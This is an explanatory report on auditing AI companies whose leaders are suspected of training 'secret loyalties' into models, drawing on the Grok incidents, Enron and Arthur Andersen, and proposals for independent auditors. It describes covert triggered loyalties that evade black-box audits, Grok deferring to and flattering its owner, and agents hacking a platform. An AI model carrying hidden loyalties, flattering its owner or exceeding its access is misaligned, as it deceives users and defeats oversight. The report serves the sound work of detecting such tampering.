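# External audits of AI developers when the company's leaders are the suspects

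## What changes when the company's leaders are the suspects

In an external audit of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine its models, records and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual purpose as using non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. In such an audit, the company's managers willingly sign the contract, explain the systems and answer questions, and the auditor looks for weaknesses that the managers presumably want to know about too.

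An audit is harder when the company's managers are the suspects. Suppose a director or a regulator has reason to think that a chief executive had a model trained to favour the chief executive's own interests without telling its users. The auditor will need a contract, records, systems and witnesses, and the chief executive has power over all of them.

### How a company builds a model

A large language model produces text, computer code or instructions to other software by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) set during training. Engineers do not write rules for that behaviour, and nobody can work it out by reading the weights the way a programmer reads code.

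Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour through worked examples, ratings by people or other models, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a typical process that uses text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and material written by other models, followed by substantial post-training towards a published statement of values. The company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. When it deploys the model to customers, it usually adds filters, tools such as web search, and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

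Someone who wants a model to serve them covertly could intervene at any of these points, but insiders have better options than outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that an outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training, without knowing whether it will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, who can study the company's filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than pre-training data. A system prompt is even easier to alter. The change takes minutes, but anyone who can see the prompt can read the added text.

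The kind of access a company grants limits what an auditor can find. Black-box access lets the auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's weights and internal activity. Neither includes access to the training data, company emails or staff.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance a particular actor's interests, and does not disclose to users, auditors or operators (the businesses that run the model in their own products). This actor is called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives an executive at an AI company and a hostile state as examples of principals. The activation condition is the set of circumstances in which the model acts on its loyalty.

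Such loyalties vary in how broadly they activate and in how wide a range of actions they allow. A model with a narrow activation condition behaves normally until it encounters a specific trigger, such as a password or the name of a certain company, while a model with a broad one treats every conversation as a possible chance to help the principal. The action may be prearranged, such as inserting a particular flaw into a program, or whatever the model judges most useful to the principal at that moment. Any activation condition can be combined with either kind of action, so a model could wait for a password and then decide for itself how to help.

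In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of three sizes with narrow secret loyalties, which black-box techniques seldom caught. Whether anyone can build a model with a broad secret loyalty using present methods is still an open question.

Kwon and colleagues define secret loyalties as concealed, unlike overt ones, such as a directive that a company writes into its published specification of how a model should behave. Customers can object to an overt loyalty or take their business elsewhere, and legislators can regulate it.

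### Error, fraud and the word of managers

Accountants distinguish error from fraud by intent. A clerk who misplaces a decimal point and a finance director who invents a sale may leave the same wrong figure in the ledger. An auditor looking for error can recalculate, take samples and ask the staff what happened, since people who made an honest mistake have little reason to mislead. If the figure is fraudulent, the staff's explanation and the supporting invoice may be false too.

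A model may favour its maker's chief executive because someone deliberately trained it to, because its training data included a lot of flattering text about that person, or because it learned to give the owner's opinion the most weight. The outputs could be identical in all three cases, but only the deliberate one is a secret loyalty. Testing can therefore establish that the model favours somebody, but to determine intent the auditor has to check records of who asked for what and talk to the people who did the work.

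Ordinary audit practice is unreliable when a company's leaders are the suspects. Auditors routinely accept management representations, which are formal statements by managers that count as evidence, for instance that the company has handed over all relevant records or declared every training run. They also talk mainly to the contacts the company puts forward. Both habits save a great deal of time and are reasonable if the managers are honest. But when the managers are suspects, a representation amounts to a denial by the accused, who have also chosen most of the people the auditor interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

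Authorisation also stops being a useful test. An investigator can catch a rogue engineer by checking the model for changes that have no approval on file, but this check can miss changes made by an executive, who can supply the approval. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change with every signature the company's rules require still violates integrity if it is secret from everyone it affects.

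### What executives control

The first concern is the auditor's contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers give outside assessors access to non-public information through custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An executive who fears the result can delay the start, exclude a model from the audit or insist on confidentiality, and give a commercial reason for each.

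Executives also direct the people who run the company's logs and permissions, so they can decide what the systems record, how long the records are kept and who may read them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can justify unusual access as a legitimate business need, and may influence internal reviews. Somebody may question a junior engineer who copies a checkpoint at night, but a chief technology officer would have many plausible explanations for doing the same, and the person asking would probably be a subordinate.

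That subordinate's pay, promotion and references depend on the same leaders, as do those of almost everyone else who could tell an auditor what happened. The board of directors has formal power over the chief executive but learns about the company largely from the chief executive. Even well-designed audit procedures assume that this information is reliable. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, and that full, unredacted reports go to boards and company executives. If those executives were the suspects, both steps would show them the evidence.

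A model's behaviour in public use is much harder for executives to control, because anyone can question it and post the answer. People found the nearest public examples of the problem this way.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and also answers users on Musk's social network, X. xAI left Grok's system prompt open for inspection, and in February 2025 X users noticed a new line instructing Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point."

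That sentence may well be true, but it is a management representation, a statement by one senior manager that another had no part in the matter. The prompt was public, so outsiders could confirm what the instruction was and whom it protected, but they could not confirm who had asked for it. xAI did not name the employee, and there is no public sign that anyone outside the company saw the change log or the related messages.

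Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company's statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI had carried out "a thorough investigation". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The company promised new checks on employees and said it would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

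The May change promoted a political theme and did not shield a named person, so it resembles a secret loyalty less than the February change did. It was also far too conspicuous to stay hidden. Twice in three months, by xAI's own account, an employee changed the instructions of a widely used model without effective review. Controls that loose make a rogue employee believable, but they would not have stopped an executive either, so they don't help distinguish between the two explanations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. xAI's published findings from its investigation of itself did not resolve that question.

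The July incident was of a different kind because nothing in the prompt explained Grok's behavior. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users saw that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison, using a paid account, asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison, 2025). On the first attempt, its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and it then answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of "you", Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table.

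Willison also got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model could identify its maker and its maker's owner, and fell back on the owner's views when asked for an opinion. Four days later xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also said a fix to the underlying model was on its way, which implies that the tendency was in the weights rather than the prompt.

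The evidence leans towards error. Anyone designing a covert loyalty would be unlikely to let the model display its searches for the principal's posts, and an outsider reached the same explanation as the company before the company published it. Kwon and colleagues write that the model was found to consult one individual's views "systematically", which is stronger than Willison's mixed results support. Still, outsiders examined only outputs, visible reasoning and prompts. A tendency in the weights comes from training, so an instruction to defer to Musk, if there was one, would have left a trace in Grok 4's post-training data or in the standards xAI used to score its answers. There is no public sign that anyone independent looked at either.

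Grok drew attention again in November 2025 for praising Musk extravagantly, claiming, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning prompts written to provoke such answers, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

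### A later case, and what it lacks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI company's leaders ordering a secret loyalty. This is weak reassurance, because a successful one would stay hidden. Without a confirmed case, the argument rests on the opportunity leaders have, on experiments and on analogy.

The closest later episode concerns Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's system card, a 319-page disclosure document, described a restriction on requests for help with developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since revised. Under that wording, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by means such as altering the prompt or steering its internal activity.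 Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic left this restriction out of the launch announcement, where it listed three other restricted areas and promised that users would know when those restrictions applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company made the restriction visible and apologised after a day of protest.

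This restriction was not a secret loyalty as defined above, because Anthropic disclosed it, though obscurely, and presented it as a policy against speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards. None of these accounts identifies who approved it. It matters here because a developer could make a leading model quietly give worse answers on one class of request, and the public learned of it because people read the disclosure. Without the disclosure, users would have had to infer the restriction from slightly disappointing answers.

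### How likely is it?

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives partly because of their access and partly because of their motive. They argue that if capabilities jump suddenly, a frontier company's leaders may face exceptional temptation or pressure to make a very powerful system personally loyal. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. Those cases show that corporate leaders sometimes deceive the people who check on them, but not how often AI executives would do so.

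The same authors give more restrained estimates than that passage suggests. They rank states as the most likely attackers and call insiders "moderately likely", but they group executives with foreign recruits and aggrieved staff, so executives get no estimate of their own. They also warn that junior engineers have hands-on access to training and attract less notice than a senior leader would. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme persistently for a principal, but expected this to change soon. They wrote before the stronger models of late 2026, and a loyalty that only activates on a trigger requires none of those abilities.

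An owner who wants a partisan chatbot can build one openly, so secrecy is worth the trouble only when exposure would bring prosecution, lost customers or a staff revolt. An executive would also normally need engineers to train the model, and any of them could become a witness. One commenter on the Fable essay guessed that Anthropic disclosed its restriction for roughly this reason, because hiding it would have alienated its own researchers and a leak would have done far more damage. The need for engineers becomes a weaker check as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, since an executive could give the order to an agent instead. The law may not deter much either. Banerjee and Aarne believe the main American computer-crime statute remains untested against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

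An auditor who suspects particular leaders can at least test how the model treats those people and their interests. Kwon and colleagues stress that a secret loyalty, unlike a model's accidental misbehaviour, has a specific beneficiary. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, knowing whom the model was loyal to improved detection, though the detection rate remained low overall.

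## Choosing an auditor the suspects do not appoint, pay or dismiss

At most companies, the executives hire the auditor, approve its invoices and decide whether to renew its contract. Such an auditor can come to serve the interests of the organisation it audits, even without a bribe or a conscious decision to do so. This is called auditor capture. The best-documented case is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and its client Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

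### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen audited Enron's published accounts and also sold Enron consulting and internal audit services, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

Andersen also advised on the deals that later brought Enron down, so its auditors were judging accounting that their own firm had helped to design. Enron moved debts and losses off its own books into partnerships and special-purpose entities (separate companies created for a particular transaction). Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships and made money from them. In late 2001 Enron's board set up a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to investigate. According to the Powers report, as quoted by CNN (2002), Andersen advised extensively on how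 to structure the deals and charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of them.

On 6 February 2001, Andersen executives met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about the off-balance-sheet partnerships and how much Fastow, then Enron's finance chief, was earning from one of them. According to documents that Fox News described, they estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks. The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reports that Andersen later called the meeting a standard annual review. It may well have been, in which case the routine procedure worked to the extent that executives who knew the main warning signs considered whether to drop Enron, but they decided to keep it.

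Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, had been complaining about Enron since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He belonged to the Professional Standards Group, an internal unit that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster, and he took what he called a "jaded view" of the Raptors, special-purpose entities that kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off Enron's books. The Houston team that audited Enron went ahead regardless, and some of its memos wrongly recorded that Bass agreed. The team did not correct them until the autumn of 2001.

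Enron executives complained about Bass to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, and Andersen took Bass off Enron work in 2001. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes a handwritten note by an Andersen executive: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Bass had never raised the Raptors with Enron himself, and wrote that he was "perplexed as to how the client even knows I was consulted". Someone at Andersen had evidently identified him to Enron as the source of the trouble.

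Andersen's Enron team destroyed documents that autumn. On 9 October 2001 Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was "highly probable". The next day Michael Odom, an Andersen partner, told a training meeting that if staff destroyed something under the firm's normal retention policy and a lawsuit was filed a day later, "that's great". The same policy forbade destruction once anyone had threatened litigation. Temple and Duncan nevertheless kept reminding the Enron team to follow it, and after Duncan's meetings on 23 October the team destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic files. At least two colleagues cautioned him. The shredding continued after the SEC opened a formal investigation on 30 October and stopped on 9 November, the day after Andersen received a subpoena.

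Federal prosecutors obtained an indictment of Andersen in March 2002. In June a jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding, and it soon gave up auditing public companies. On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, because the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The justices did not rule that the audits were sound or that the firm was innocent. By then, little of the firm remained. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty to witness tampering, later withdrew his plea.

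### The mechanisms of capture

The people who audit an AI developer need protection for their own pay and prospects, as well as a cap on their firm's revenue from each client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit firm avoid material dependence on any one client, and note that other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Andersen would have met that limit easily. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, pointed out that Enron's fees were a fraction of 1 per cent of the income of a $10 billion organisation, and argued that they could not have swayed the firm, as CFO reported. But Duncan and his team, whose job was to audit Enron, had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. Such a cap may also be hard to meet, because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

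Fees matter more when management is in practice the auditor's customer. Formally, an auditor reports to a company's shareholders and directors, but the finance department deals with the auditor every week and complains if it dislikes the answers. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the Powers committee faulted Andersen for not telling the board about its concerns over Enron's internal controls. Andersen also deferred to management over Enron's earnings release of October 2001. Enron described a charge of $1.01 billion as "non-recurring", Andersen expressed doubts, and Enron refused to change the wording. Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, then suggested that David Duncan, the lead partner on the Enron audit, delete some language from his memo that might imply Andersen had concluded the release was misleading.

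Staff also moved from Andersen to Enron. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had worked at Andersen, and Bass's emails mention a claim that Bass had a "problem" with him. An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it, and one who used to work with the client's accountants is inclined to believe them. But these moves can also help an investigation. Sherron Watkins, the Enron accountant who warned in August 2001 of an approaching scandal, had worked for Duncan at Andersen, and she took her concerns to both Enron and a friend at Andersen, according to another Fox News report.

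AI auditors and AI developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, many of whom own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between the two in either direction, though recent employees could still do narrow technical work as subcontractors if a long wait would exclude too many experts. That compromise is riskier when executives are the suspects, because a former employee who knows where a training team keeps its records may also owe their career to one of the suspects.

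Even an auditor with no plans to change jobs can be biased without knowing it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, and much of the evidence in accounting is ambiguous. In one of their experiments, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the company's accounts complied with the rules.

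In that experiment, an imaginary client was enough to shift professional judgement. No money changed hands, so the experiment did not measure how large the effect is when a real contract is at stake. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty will face evidence at least as ambiguous, such as a batch of training examples that flatter the chief executive and might be an instruction, a joke or an accident. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract will find the innocent explanation a little easier to believe. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted companies to engage auditors for a fixed term, with no power to dismiss them during it or rehire them afterwards. They did not think disclosing conflicts of interest would solve the problem.

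### The Gujarat pollution trial

The strongest experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested what would happen if plants lost that choice.

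The study covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants, which the researchers called backchecking. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

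Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a plant. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest auditors.

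The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the fear of a second visit. There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect at an AI company. A second team can measure a smokestack's true emissions, but a secret loyalty may produce no visible behaviour until its activation condition occurs. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, an established market of auditors and a regulator that could already require an audit, while AI has few frontier developers and few people able to examine them.

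An oversight body could still backcheck an auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat the audit with the same access. The oversight body could also give auditors a set of ordinary models mixed with a model organism, which is a model with a known hidden behaviour, and see whether they report that behaviour. This would test both the auditor's skill and candour, but not their willingness to accuse a powerful client, since no executive's reputation would depend on the result.

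### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded to Enron and other accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which covers the financial accounts of publicly traded companies. Several of its rules address what went wrong at Andersen. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. The auditor may not sell bookkeeping, internal auditing, financial systems design or several other services to a company it audits, and the committee must approve any services that remain legal, such as tax advice. The lead partner must rotate off the account after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the audit firm must give up the client for a year.

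Chief executives and finance chiefs also have to certify the accounts personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. As Hasnas notes in an article on the Andersen decision, the Act also superseded the obstruction law that prosecutors had used against the firm. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them, but the company under audit still pays its auditor.

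The evidence for the restrictions on consulting is mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a financially distressed client might fail. But Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to report earnings that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and fees for systems design or internal auditing, both of which Congress had banned, but they found some link with fees for a miscellaneous category of other services.

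All three studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, so other differences between those companies could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. The studies also don't address the largest conflict of interest, which is that an auditor with no consulting income still depends on the client for the audit fee. If Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore are right, banning consulting removes one source of bias, but the audit fee is still enough to bias the auditor.

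The evidence for inspection is better. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their home governments refused it entry. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Like the Gujarat result, this suggests that auditors behave better when somebody may check their work.

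The checks have to be a surprise, though. KPMG, one of the Big Four audit firms, hired former PCAOB employees and through them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It used the lists to revise its files before the inspections, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. A body that checks AI auditors would need to make departing staff wait before joining an audit firm, and to keep its choice of cases secret from the auditors it was about to test.

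### How AI evaluators are funded

AI evaluators get their money from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, started with philanthropic grants and has also done paid work for developers.

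AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, designs standards for audits and may take part in pilots, but it does not plan to become an audit firm. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Its co-founder Miles Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include foundations, individual donors, an AI insurance company and some current and former non-executive employees of AI developers, and that no funder provides a majority of the money. He also mentions offers of computing credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

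An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but it still depends on the developer for access to models. An evaluator that displeases a developer may not see the next model, and a non-profit that exists to examine frontier models can hardly do without them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence creates implicit pressure to avoid or soften awkward findings. The developer's executives control access, which plays much the same part here as fees did at Andersen.

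In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Embedded evaluators can see more, which could help them find a secret loyalty. But they work among the company's staff on terms the company sets, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing results have already begun.

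New state laws make audits more common but do not settle who should choose the auditor when a company's leaders are the suspects. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of their assessments of catastrophic risk. California will certify independent verification organizations, its term for qualified outside evaluators, but does not require any developer to use one. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state selects up to five of these organizations. A legal duty to have an audit helps because executives cannot call it off. But if they can choose among the qualified firms, they can look for the most lenient one.

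### Who could appoint the auditor

Each possible appointer has some independence from the executives, and each depends on somebody who could stop the audit or weaken it.

| Who appoints | Main advantage | Who could block the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Speed and easy access | The suspects, at any point |
| Independent directors | Formal authority over the chief executive | A controlling shareholder who can replace the directors; executives who withhold information from them |
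| A regulator | Legal power over the company | Legislators who deny it powers or money; politicians close to the suspects; the company, by suing |
| A court | Orders that the company must obey | A judge who finds too little evidence; the company, by appealing |
| An insurer | A financial interest in measuring risk accurately | The company, by changing insurer or going without cover |
| A pooled fund | Payment that does not depend on the client's approval | Developers that refuse to contribute or to admit the auditor; industry members of the fund's board |

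Independent directors can usually act soonest, and Enron's Powers committee shows both their value and their limits. It blamed senior management, including the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. Yet all three members sat on Enron's board, and one of them, Herbert Winokur, had chaired its finance committee while the partnerships were operating. Andersen dismissed the result as "nothing more than a self-review" in a statement that Accountancy Age published. Andersen had a motive to discredit a report that blamed it, but its objection to the committee's membership was fair. The committee also could not make outsiders talk or hand over documents, a power that Neal Batson, an examiner in Enron's bankruptcy case, later had.

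In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Two directors who joined under the agreement that brought him back oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The review may have been fair, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI published only a summary. The directors supervising it had also gained their seats through a settlement with the person whose dismissal was under review. Directors who plan to investigate a chief executive do better to appoint the auditor before any such negotiation starts.

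A regulator or a court can compel a company to cooperate. Directors and insurers have no such power over unwilling witnesses outside the company. But a regulator can act only if a statute covers the suspected conduct, and a law about catastrophic risk may not cover a model that secretly favours its developer's chief executive. A court can act only if a prosecutor, shareholder or other claimant has enough evidence to bring a case, which is a problem when the audit is meant to find that evidence. Court involvement also doesn't guarantee that the auditor is independent of the company. When American prosecutors settle a corporate case on condition that the company accepts an outside monitor, the company normally proposes the candidates and pays the one selected.

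Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works better for accidents than for secret loyalties. A model that tilts its advice towards a principal for years might never cause a loss that anyone claims for, and policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the company's leaders. An insurer could still make an audit a condition of cover, but it would have less leverage over a rich developer that didn't much need the policy.

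A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat design. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, and a body that none of them controlled would use it to pay auditors. Kalkar and colleagues treat how to collect the money, how to allocate it and how to select auditors as separate design questions. This is sensible, because a fund that let each developer pick its auditor would fix only the payment problem. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. A fund also gives an auditor no right to enter a building or copy a checkpoint, so somebody with legal authority has to grant that right.

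In the most defensible arrangement, therefore, a regulator or court orders the audit, and an independent body draws the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts. The fund pays a fee fixed in advance. The auditor can be dismissed before the end of the term only with the consent of whoever ordered the audit, and for stated reasons such as a breach of security. The same protection should cover individual members of the team. Otherwise, a company that cannot replace the firm may still get it to remove a particular auditor, as Enron got Arthur Andersen to remove Carl Bass.

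No AI developer operates under such a system today. Where the law doesn't provide one, directors with no stake in the outcome could approximate it by putting the whole fee into an account that management cannot touch and asking an outside body to choose the auditor. They could also give up their own right to dismiss the auditor early and agree to terms that stop management from narrowing the investigation. This requires such directors, and a company whose founder controls the votes may not have any.

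### When the suspected principal is in government

A regulator is a poor choice of auditor if the model may be secretly loyal to the regulator's superiors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes this problem in the United States, where the main federal bodies able to test frontier models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, because either would threaten the government, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or another senior official in the same branch.

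The executive branch also has much influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other agencies decide on export licences for chips, antitrust cases and the security approvals that a product needs before the government can buy it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman expect companies to anticipate what officials want, as firms in other regulated industries do, so a secret loyalty could arise without anyone ordering it outright. They add that the access an evaluator needs to verify a model could also help officials to shape it.

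This argument is about incentives and includes no case in which this has happened. Anticipating a regulator's preferences also falls short of building a secret loyalty. The argument overstates the isolation of the federal evaluators, since the UK AI Security Institute has tested American companies' models before release, and METR and Apollo Research have also worked with developers. But a British agency must consider its own government's interests, and the non-profits rely on the developers' permission, so neither fully answers the objection.

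Their remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress. In one version of the essay they suggest the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and in the other they suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a fifteen-year term that the president cannot cut short, which is the kind of protection that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted for auditors. But Congress would still control the office's budget, and a majority loyal to the president could cut off its funding. Members of Congress might also be the beneficiaries of a secret loyalty.

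The proposed body would mainly test models, both those built for government and the commercial ones that officials use. Finding out who arranged for a model to be loyal to an official would also require records and witnesses from the company, and probably from the White House or an agency. Officials would likely resist on grounds of secrecy, so the investigation would need the support of a congressional committee with subpoena power or of a court.

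Whoever commissions an audit should list the people the model might serve before deciding who will appoint the auditor. If the only suspect is a chief executive, a regulator may be the best available choice to make the appointment. If the list includes a minister or a president, a court or legislature should appoint the auditor, and the auditor should not depend on a security clearance that the suspect's subordinates can revoke.

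## Writing a mandate the company cannot narrow

An auditor whom the suspects cannot dismiss still needs a mandate, the document that sets out what the auditor may examine, which questions to answer and who will read the result. The company's lawyers will normally want to negotiate it, and they can protect a guilty executive without lying by agreeing to an honest audit that does not cover what the executive did.

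### How a company shapes an audit without lying

A company can narrow an audit by choosing which model the auditors test. A developer keeps many checkpoints, and several versions may share a product name. If an executive had a loyalty added in the last weeks of post-training, tests of an earlier checkpoint would not find it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. Asking for the most capable models is better than letting a company nominate one, but it suits a study of what powerful agents might do on their own. It could miss a small loyal model that ranks job applicants or summarises the news.

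Dates can exclude evidence just as easily. When METR (2026) investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it looked mostly at one week, 7 to 13 July 2026. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, and invited it back twice when the first data turned out to have limitations. A one-week window is sensible for studying one attack, but it would miss any instruction an executive might have given engineers in March.

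The company also tends to choose who answers the auditors' questions. It can offer a head of safety who knows nothing about the change and leave out the contractor who wrote the training examples. The auditors may then miss the change even if every answer they get is sincere.

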